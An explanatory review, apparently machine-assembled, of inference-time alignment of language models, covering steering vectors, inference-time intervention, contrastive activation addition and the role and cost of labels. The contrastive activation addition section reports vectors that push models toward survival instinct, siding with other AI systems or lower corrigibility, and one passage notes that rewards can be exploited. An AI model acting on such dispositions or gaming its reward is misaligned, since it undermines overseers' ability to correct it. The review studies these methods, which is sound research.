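# Labels in inference-time alignment of language models, and methods that work from a model's own samples instead

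## How a model is aligned while it runs, and where labels enter

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Alignment means making that text fit what people want, such as being true, harmless, or useful. Developers do most of this in training, by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference-time alignment, also called test-time alignment, leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is producing an answer.

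Most methods of this kind still start from labeled examples, meaning examples that somebody has marked as true or false, or as better or worse than an alternative. Researchers have proposed several ways to work without labels, some of which use only text that the model itself writes. Judging those proposals requires knowing what purpose the labels served.

### Weights, input and activations

Developers usually change a model's weights for alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly on the comparisons. Both are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of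 data. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with prompting, which changes the input, and steering, which changes the intermediate results that the model computes before its output. An operator can easily restore the original model by turning steering off.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to avoid fine-tuning: it can overwrite what a model learned earlier, it takes a lot of computing and human work, and the owners of closed models don't let outsiders change the weights. The last reason favours prompting more than steering, because steering also needs access to the model's internals. The survey adds that training-free methods often need no labelled data, but this is less often true of steering. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) says that almost all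 steering methods require contrasting positive and negative samples, and calls this an inherent limitation.

### Steering vectors

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which can be treated as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Steering relies on the finding that many concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in that space. Ostermann and colleagues require this correspondence to be common and stable enough to intervene on, but not exact or universal.

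To find such a direction, researchers usually collect contrast pairs: two texts that differ in the property of interest, for instance one question followed by a flattering answer and the same question followed by a frank one. They run both texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the procedure as

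v = μ₊ − μ₋, and then h ← h + αv.

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the texts that show the behaviour, and μ₋ is the mean over those that do not. The steering vector v is their difference. While the model writes a new answer, the operator adds v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h.

An invented example with activations of only two numbers:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
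|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| B | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| C | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). If a new token's activation is (1, 1), steering at strength 1 moves it to (3, 2), and steering at strength −1, away from the behaviour, moves it to (−1, 0).

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the common recipes for building steering vectors differ mainly in how many contrast examples they use, which layer and token position they read activations from, and any further transformation they apply. Activation addition takes the difference in activations between a single pair of examples, and contrastive activation addition averages this difference over many pairs. Inference-time intervention trains a small classifier on true and false answers for each attention head, a subunit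 of a layer.

Some methods replace the mean of the differences with their principal component, the axis along which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an idealised case in which this fails. If every pair differs by the same shift, the mean recovers that shift, but the differences have no variance and so no principal component. The table above is close to this case. Its differences vary only in the second number, so their principal component lies along (0, 1) and misses the shift of 2 in the first number that all three pairs share.

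### Scoring answers with a reward model

Another family of methods works on the model's answers. In the simplest, best-of-N, the model writes N answers, a reward model scores each, and the operator keeps the highest-scoring one. Guided decoding applies the scores token by token. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) review these methods, along with tree search and repeated rewriting, in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*.

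The usual aim is a high reward with little departure from the original model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state the ideal compromise, which gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

q(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ),

where π is the original model's probability, R the reward and λ the price of departing from the original. Suppose the model gives a bad answer with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the good answer's probability rises to about 0.65. The two families overlap, since Entesari and colleagues themselves reach for this ideal by optimising steering vectors against a reward. They also warn that an imperfect reward can favour answers that exploit the evaluator without being any better.

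In this family, the labels are used to train the reward model. Developers commonly assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is a hidden quality score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and they fit r to a collection of comparisons. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies which classes of reward functions make preference data alone sufficient for picking a correct answer from the model's candidates.

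### The five places where labels enter

1. Deriving the direction. To compute a difference of means, one has to know which text belongs in which average. Fitting a reward model likewise takes a record of which answer won.
2. Orienting it. Some calculations yield an axis but not which end of it is the wanted one. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) contains the algebra for a method that takes singular vectors, a relative of principal components, from the differences between toxic and non-toxic texts. Swapping a pair turns its difference t into −t, which leaves the singular vectors unchanged. That makes the calculation immune to swapped labels, and for the same reason it cannot tell the toxic end from the other.
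3. Choosing layer and strength. Somebody has to measure the behaviour at various settings and pick one.
4. Grading samples. Where the texts come from the model itself, a person, a reward model or another language model may have to sort them into good and bad.
5. Evaluating the result. Pan and colleagues distinguish tests with fixed answers, human judgement, and grading by a language model.

Raj used separate sets of labelled examples to build the vector, choose the layer and test the result. The sets held 900, 300 and 300 examples for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction). If a method built the sycophancy vector without labels but kept the other two steps the same, it would still use 600 of the 1,500 labelled examples.

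Choosing the settings takes a substantial search. Raj tried every layer at strengths −1 and +1, then nine neighbouring layers at nine strengths between −2 and 2. He then chose the strength with the largest behavioural effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. The answer keys to those tests are also labels, though not of the behaviour. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the nonzero settings met both the behavioural and the capability criterion on fresh data; with a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason why guessing the strength is risky. In their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises with the strength α, peaks and then falls, and the location of the peak depends on the prompt.

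It also matters who supplies the label. A human label is a person's verdict on a particular example. A judge-model label is a language model's verdict, which is cheaper, but the judge's standards come from its own training, which usually included human preferences. Naming a behaviour doesn't require a verdict on any example. Ostermann and colleagues illustrate activation addition with the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and whoever writes those two words chooses only what to look for and which end is wanted. A method counts as label-free here if it derives its intervention without labels on individual examples, even if it names the behaviour or uses labels at the other places.

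### What random label errors do

Take a set with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the text. Of the texts with a positive label, a share 1 − e really are positive and a share e are negative, so their expected mean is (1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋. For the texts with a negative label it is (1 − e)μ₋ + eμ₊. Subtracting the second from the first gives

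(1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋).

Random label flips shrink the vector but don't change its direction. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proved the equivalent result for a classifier that compares a new item with two class averages. Flipping each label with probability e multiplies the classifier's scores by 1 − 2e and changes nothing else.

With contrast pairs, a labeling mistake swaps the two texts and turns their difference d into −d, so the expected difference is (1 − e)d − ed, again (1 − 2e)d. In the invented table, swapping pair A gives the vector (2/3, 5/3), swapping B gives (2/3, −1), and swapping C gives (2/3, 1/3). Their average is (2/3, 1/3), a third of (2, 1), which matches the formula for e = 1/3. But the formula describes the average over many sets, and two of these three vectors point well away from (2, 1), so a mistake in a small set can still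 change the vector's direction.

Only scatter at right angles to the true direction tilts the vector, so this scatter determines how many more pairs are needed to make up for the errors. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its sideways deviation without changing the size, so the sideways error over n pairs still shrinks as 1/√n. However, the swaps also multiply the vector's length by 1 − 2e, so the same sideways error tilts it further. Restoring the precision of clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

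| Error rate e | Length that remains | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |

At an error rate of 0.4, Raj's 900 sycophancy pairs would fix the direction about as well as 36 clean ones.

The same factor appears in preference training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects DPO for randomly flipped labels and bounds the remaining error by a multiple of 1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the bound as low as it would be without flips takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. However, the result is only an upper bound on the error, and the proof assumes a known error rate e and a simplified model.

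The difference of means works only when e is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the vector points backwards. Unequal group sizes matter little because both averages are still mixtures of μ₊ and μ₋, so their difference stays on the same line and only the shrinking factor changes. The method depends more on the assumption that, within each group, mistakes are independent of the texts' activations.

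The result does not hold for every way of finding a direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that logistic regression and similar linear classifiers can do no better than guessing on a specially constructed data set, at any nonzero rate of label errors. In their test on such data with 40% of labels flipped, a standard classifier misclassified 42% of the items on average, and the averaging method misclassified none. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, removes most of the difference.

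### What systematic errors do

If graders tend to mark confident statements as true, the texts labeled "true" will include too many confident ones, and the difference of means will pick up a component along confidence. Or suppose that 30% of the pairs contrast some other property, whose difference is (−1, 2). The expected vector is then 0.7 · (2, 1) + 0.3 · (−1, 2) = (1.1, 1.3), which is 23 degrees off the correct direction, (2, 1). More pairs of the same kind only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. Such bias is a particular concern when a model's own rankings replace labels, because its ranking mistakes may well depend on the same activations that the method compares.

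In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on six behaviours in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 800 pairs for each vector and 200 for testing. Swapping pairs at random made the vector much shorter but barely changed its direction. Steering still weakened clearly for most behaviours once more than 20% of pairs were swapped, but they had set the steering strength on the clean vector, and they expect that retuning it would undo almost all of the damage. Using ten times as many pairs barely changed the average loss, which is consistent with shrinkage that depends only on e.

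Pairs made for a different behaviour did turn the vector towards that behaviour. Steering often began to induce it as well, though in the two larger models this side effect sometimes did not appear. Replacing the ordinary mean with a robust one, which gives less weight to outlying points, prevented most of the harm when the two behaviours had opposed directions. The robust mean was less reliable when the directions were similar, and in one case it gave less weight to the good pairs and pulled the vector further towards the wrong behaviour.

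## Steering with labelled examples: inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition

Later papers often compare new steering methods with two from 2023 that use labelled examples. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts selected attention heads towards truthful answers. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one vector at one layer, and works with any behaviour that a two-option question can capture. Both are baselines for AlignEZ, a label-free method covered later.

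### How inference-time intervention works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed ITI on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. Small classifiers applied to the model's activations could often tell true answers from false ones, yet the model itself frequently wrote false answers. Li and colleagues reported a 40% gap between the two accuracies. This comparison favours the classifiers, because random guessing gets about half of true-or-false judgments right, and there is no similar baseline for free writing.

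The labels came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on which people often hold mistaken beliefs. Each question comes with 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers on average. Listing every answer separately gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, each marked true or false. The method then runs as follows:

1. Run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
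2. Train a probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs. A probe is a linear classifier, which here gives an activation x the probability σ(θ · x) of belonging to a true answer, where θ is a list of learned weights.
3. Test each probe on the remaining fifth and rank the heads by accuracy. Many probes did no better than guessing. The best one, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.
4. Keep the K best heads and leave the others alone.
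5. For each of these heads, choose a direction u. Two candidates are the probe's own weights and the difference between the mean activations of true and false answers. Measure s, the standard deviation of the activations along u.
6. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head at every new token: x ← x + α·s·u.

Because of the factor s, the strength α is measured in standard deviations. At α = 15, if a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along u, they shift by 3 in that direction. The shift is constant, so an operator can add it to the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds anyway), and steering then requires no extra computation.

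Li and colleagues chose K and α by grid search, settling on 48 heads and a strength of 15. Their main measure multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would score zero, because that reply counts as true but not informative. As they increased the strength, the model gave that reply more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

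### Where ITI uses labels

ITI uses labels at four of the five places where they can enter. For most of their results, Li and colleagues found directions on half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They therefore used about 2,960 labelled answers to find and orient each direction and to select the heads. The grid search used 81 questions, or about 590 labelled answers at the average of 7.2 per question.

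The search also required judging new text, since the model writes different answers at each setting. Two GPT-3 models, fine-tuned as judges, supplied these judgements and the final scores. Li and colleagues checked the judges by grading LLaMA's answers themselves without knowing which were steered. The judges slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but did not favour steered or unsteered answers. Building the direction did not require grading the model's own samples, because the answers in TruthfulQA were already written and labelled.

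ITI can also work with far fewer labels, with as few as 40 samples according to the paper. These samples are probably questions, since 5% of TruthfulQA is 41 questions. Those questions have about 300 labelled answers in total.

Much of the gain came from selecting which heads to shift. On LLaMA 7B, the combined score was 30.5% without steering, 35.4% with every head shifted, and 42.3% with only the selected heads shifted, using the best strength for each steered version. Selection accounts for 6.9 of the 11.8 points gained. A method that found its directions without labels but still picked heads by labelled accuracy would keep much of the benefit of labels.

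### The 2023 results

In the best-known result, ITI raised the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract describes these figures as truthfulness, but the share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The combined score of Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

On plain LLaMA 7B, Li and colleagues also compared several uses of a small set of labels, limited to 5% of the questions:

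| Use of the labels | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 |
| ITI | 43.5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 |
| Worked examples and ITI | 51.4 |

Showing the model some correct answers in its prompt worked better than steering it. A label-free method that outperforms ITI may therefore still do worse than a prompt built from the labels ITI uses.

The directions carried over to other tests to some extent. Without retuning, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. GPT-4 wrote the false answer choices for the first two tests.

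### The paper's test of a label-free direction

Li and colleagues also tried a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for an axis that separates the two members of each true-false pair without labels showing which is true. They tuned the steering strength separately for each direction on LLaMA 7B.

| Direction | Best strength α | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 |
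| Random | 20 | 31.2 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 |

The label-free CCS direction gained 2.9 points, about two thirds of the gain from the labelled probe weights but only a quarter of the gain from the labelled difference of means. The paper gives standard deviations for the random and labelled directions but none for CCS, so the 1.4-point gap between CCS and the probe weights may be noise.

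The CCS run also used labels at every step except the calculation of the axis itself. Li and colleagues built its pairs by drawing one true and one false answer to each question, which requires knowing which answers are true. CCS cannot determine which end of its axis is the true one, so they used labels to orient it. They also ranked the heads with the labelled probes and tuned the strength as before.

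CCS also had less data, with two answers per question compared with about seven for the other methods. That probably explains little of the gap, because truthfulness soon stopped improving when Li and colleagues gave ITI more labelled questions. They took this as a sign that unsupervised methods might be able to find these directions too.

The gap between the two labelled directions is larger than the one between CCS and the probe weights, possibly because a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups, which need not be the line joining their averages. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1), as in the invented table earlier, and that within each group the first number has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives less weight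 to the noisier first number. The result is (0.5, 1), which is 37 degrees away from (2, 1). But moving an activation from the average false answer to the average true one still takes a shift of (2, 1). Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful writing.

### Contrastive activation addition

CAA uses neither probes nor head selection. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour. In one question about corrigibility, the developers ask a model to agree to use more slang, and the options are to consent or to refuse. Each question yields one contrast pair, made by adding "(A)" to the question in one text and "(B)" in the other, so the two texts differ by a single letter.

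The steering vector is the usual mean difference in activations over all pairs, measured at the answer letter in one layer. While the model answers, the operator adds a multiple of this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

A single letter can stand for a whole behaviour because the model tends to go on to justify whichever option it has just given. However, the activations also differ between A and B, whatever the question. This difference cancels out of the average only if the option matching the behaviour is A about as often as B. Otherwise, the vector partly encodes the letter.

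A label here is a decision about which option shows the behaviour. People wrote most of the questions, but GPT-4 generated those for hallucination and refusal, so the labels for these two behaviours came from a language model. Building the seven vectors took 4,911 labelled questions. Panickssery and colleagues reserved another 50 per behaviour for testing, but also used them to choose the best layer, which makes the measured effects somewhat optimistic. Raj used separate questions for choosing the layer and for testing. The risk of overestimating the effects is limited because the best layers were nearly the same for all behaviours (layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model, and usually 14 or 15 in the larger).

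The table gives results for Llama 2 13B Chat, steered at layer 13. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the option showing the behaviour. The last column gives the score with a one-sentence instruction to behave that way and no steering.

| Behaviour | Labelled questions | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
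| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, and adding it raised all but sycophancy, which fell slightly even though its vector was built from 1,000 labelled questions. Instructing the model to show the behaviour needed no labelled examples and worked better than adding the vector for immediate reward, sycophancy and refusal. But subtracting the vector brought five of the seven scores lower than instructing the model to behave in the opposite way did.

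Multiple-choice scores don't always predict how a steering vector affects free text. GPT-4 graded answers to open questions from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the sycophancy vector raised the average grade from 0.58 to 1.26, although it had lowered the multiple-choice score in this model as well. Adding the refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score from 0.74 to 0.89 but left the grade for open answers at 4.62.

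Steering had little effect on the larger model's general ability. On a sample of MMLU questions, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The effect on truthfulness was also small. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the model's TruthfulQA score by 0.02, and adding the vector lowered it by 0.03.

CAA adds the same vector whether or not the model is already showing the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the chosen strength doesn't fully determine how the model will behave. ITI has the same weakness, and newer labelled methods are designed to avoid it by adjusting the intervention to the model's state.

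### Labelled steering on TruthfulQA in 2025 and 2026

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) keeps ITI's labelled answers and head probes but changes when the intervention happens. The model starts answering without steering. After each token, the probes of the 24 best heads estimate the probability p that the answer is going wrong. If p exceeds a threshold, such as 0.4, the model discards its last ten tokens and continues from there with steering at strength p·α. If α is 60 and p is 0.7, the strength is 42.

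On Llama 2 7B Chat, the combined score for true and informative answers rose from 66.50% without steering to 80.56%, and to 83.94% in a version that replaces the probes with mean activations. In the same test, ITI scored 76.11%. CAA scored 60.03%, worse than no steering, because the share of informative answers fell from 99.51% to 83.84%, even though more answers were true.

Most of the improvement over ITI came from the timing. When Cheng and colleagues kept the trigger and the rewriting but used a fixed strength, the combined score was 82.08%, slightly above the 80.56% with variable strength. Variable strength did better on multiple-choice questions, however. When the method did not step back ten tokens, the score fell to 62.11%, again lower than with no steering. The model has usually written the misleading part by the time the probes detect a false answer.

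The method still depends on labels. It beat the unsteered model with 496 labelled answers, a fifth of the training data, and its scores generally kept rising until it had roughly 2,000 answers, about four fifths of the data.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the push at every layer. They start with an ordinary difference of means between labelled groups, and call its length μ and its unit direction v. The dot product v · h then measures how much of the wanted feature an activation h already contains. The operator sets a target of λμ, where λ is the chosen strength, and the push at each layer is

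(λμ − v · h) · Kv.

In the invented example, the difference of means is (2, 1), so μ is 2.24, which is also the target when λ is 1. An activation of (1, 1) has a component of 1.34 along v, which is 0.89 below the target, so the method pushes it forward. An activation of (3, 2) has a component of 3.58, which is 1.34 above the target, so the method pushes it back. CAA would add (2, 1) to both activations.

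K is a matrix that accounts for how later layers change the push. To compute it, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear function and apply the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering. This method finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of their size and the distance from the target. They compute K once, in advance, because a layer's linear approximation varies fairly little between prompts.

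The table brings together the combined scores from both papers. For Cheng and colleagues, it uses the better of their two versions.

| Model | Tested by | No steering | ITI | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Cheng and colleagues | 66.50 | 76.11 | 83.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skifstad and colleagues | 48.64 | 47.54 | 67.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | Skifstad and colleagues | 46.22 | 53.24 | 63.63 |
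| Qwen2.5 14B | Skifstad and colleagues | 53.17 | 57.01 | 76.28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Skifstad and colleagues | 55.29 | 53.24 | 84.70 |

The Qwen models' high scores came with a drop in MMLU accuracy, from 78.80% to 71.66% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 82.83% to 75.40% in the larger one. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for its main score and did not use MMLU in the tuning, so these losses are a fair sign of side effects. Llama 3 8B lost no accuracy on MMLU, but on that model the method beat a simpler controller with the same target by only 0.64 points, less than the variation between runs.

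Both papers used the same pair of fine-tuned judge models, which differ from the GPT-3 judges of 2023, so Alpaca's 65.1% can't be compared directly with these figures. TruthfulQA also has flaws, which the next section covers.

The ITI column matters most for judging label-free methods. In these tests, ITI gained 9.6 points on one model but lost 2.1 on Qwen2.5 32B, so a label-free method that only matched ITI on Qwen2.5 32B would have done worse than leaving the model alone. The best scores are also not an upper limit for labelled steering, since Cheng and colleagues surpassed ITI by making better use of the same kind of labels.

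### Behaviours that labelled vectors steer unreliably

The odd result for sycophancy is part of a wider pattern. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that how reliably a steering vector works depends heavily on the behaviour, and some behaviours hardly respond. Even a vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular prompt, or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality to find out why. Two properties of the labelled training pairs predicted how reliable steering would be.

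One is whether the pairs agree on a direction. Braun measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two invented sets of differences show why the average alone can mislead:

| Set | Differences | Mean | Average cosine similarity with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, −1), (2, 3), (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.82 |
| Second | (6, −3), (−2, 5), (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.56 |

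Both sets give the same steering vector, but one pair in the second set is almost at right angles to it, so the vector represents that pair badly. Steering was less reliable for behaviours whose pairs disagreed in this way.

The other predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. If their activations largely overlap there, moving an activation along the vector does not clearly take it from one behaviour to the other.

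More labelled pairs would not necessarily help. They make the average more precise, as the calculation of label errors showed, but do not reduce the disagreement between individual pairs. Changing the form of the examples also made little difference when Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

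Braun's explanation is that a model may represent some behaviours in a way that no single direction captures. If so, a label-free method that also adds one fixed vector would have the same difficulty, however it finds the vector. Someone who already has labelled pairs can calculate both predictors before steering to see where the labelled baseline is likely to be weak.

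## What dependence on labels costs

Labels for steering cost less than labels for training because a steering vector needs so few of them, but relying on labels has other drawbacks. A direction found from labels on one task often fails on another and can reflect the labellers' habits as well as their judgements, and for some behaviours nobody can supply the labels.

### The price of a label

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the cost of one human preference label at about $0.67, a figure from a 2024 paper. Their substitute costs about $0.005 per sample. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a reference answer, and a program scores each candidate by its similarity to that answer. A judge model that compares two answers directly does a slightly different job, but probably costs about the same.

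Simpler labels cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, Prolific workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 each. GPT-5.2 did the same work for about $0.001 per comment. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, $0.083 buys about 25 seconds of work, which may be enough to label a short comment but not to compare two long answers.

The number of labels can be small. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, built one vector from 100 preference pairs in mathematics and another from 100 pairs in programming. Their method, PaLRS, computes the difference between the mean activations of preferred and rejected answers at many layers and token positions. It then keeps the difference vector with the largest component along the mean activation of the preferred answers,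 which requires no further labels.

Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, PaLRS raised scores by an average of 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by the same amount on HumanEval, a programming test. The vectors also did better than DPO trained on the same 100 pairs, although developers usually give DPO thousands. However, La Cava and Tagarelli searched over data subsets and steering strengths and report the best configurations, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The search also needed graded answers, which brings the number of labels above 100.

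Raj's count of 1,500 examples for sycophancy is fuller because it includes the examples used to choose the layer and test the result. The table shows what both counts would cost at the prices from Lee and colleagues.

| What the labels cover | Labels | People, at $0.67 | GPT-4o, at $0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour, 100 pairs | 100 | $67 | $0.50 |
| Fifty behaviours, 100 pairs each | 5,000 | $3,350 | $25 |
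| One behaviour, 1,500 examples | 1,500 | $1,005 | $7.50 |
| Fifty behaviours, 1,500 examples each | 75,000 | $50,250 | $375 |

These costs exclude writing the examples and instructing the annotators, and having three people judge every example would triple the cost of human annotation. They are still modest compared with the cost of collecting human preference data for training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

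### Directions that fail on other tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether a vector for truthfulness works across different kinds of questions. They found directions in Llama 2 7B Chat from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used for ITI, and used them to classify answers from eight other data sets.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Average on eight other data sets (%) |
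|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Probe weights | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference of means | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model to classify | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The difference of means, which steered best in the original ITI experiments, did little better than guessing on the other data sets. Asking the model worked better on those data sets than using either direction.

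Part of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the direction. Liu and colleagues classify an answer as true if its activation has a positive dot product with the direction. If all activations shift between data sets, most answers can get the same label even though true ones still score higher than false ones. ITI's modest gains on other tests also suggest that a direction may still steer a model slightly on a new task even if it classifies badly there.

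The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids the threshold problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used AUROC to test whether probes could detect a model's own mistakes. Probes trained and tested on the same data set reached 0.83 to 0.95 in two models on three data sets, covering trivia, gender bias and mathematics.

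They then tested probes across ten data sets. Most scores stayed above 0.5, but the measure counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.2 became 0.8. For steering, a reversed direction would push answers the wrong way. The transferred probes rarely did better than a simple score that needs no probe and is based on the model's confidence in the words of its answer. On the trivia questions, that score reached 0.75 for one model, against 0.85 for a probe trained on the same questions. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

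Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern with seven data sets and three newer models. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions included the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general knowledge questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this result, since a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the main model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

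When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of seven data sets and tested it on the remaining one, it accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, that is an accuracy of 59%. Larger classifiers trained on the same six data sets did no better.

Sometimes a direction captures a feature of the wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they had an AUROC of about 0 on statements containing "not", so they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Testing on more statements of the original kind would not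 have revealed this problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

The position of a falsehood also affects how well probes work. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes failed on slightly longer conversations in which the lie did not come at the end. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation helped considerably.

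Label-free methods can also generalize poorly. For example, one that uses only statements about cities may find a direction that works only for those statements. Their advantage is that researchers can rerun them on the next task without collecting new labels.

### Errors and shortcuts in the labels

A model can use clues in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options to pick the true one without knowing the answer. For instance, if several false options are variants of one popular belief, the true one stands out. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported that a simple decision tree could pick the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that offers only two options, one true and one false, so that comparing them helps less.

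The main ITI results concern free text, so this trick does not explain them directly. But if TruthfulQA's true answers are more often denials, such as "Nothing happens", ITI's difference of means will include a component for denial. The poor transfer from TruthfulQA fits this explanation, although Liu and colleagues did not establish which features their probes had learned. Label-free methods' multiple-choice scores on the older version call for the same caution.

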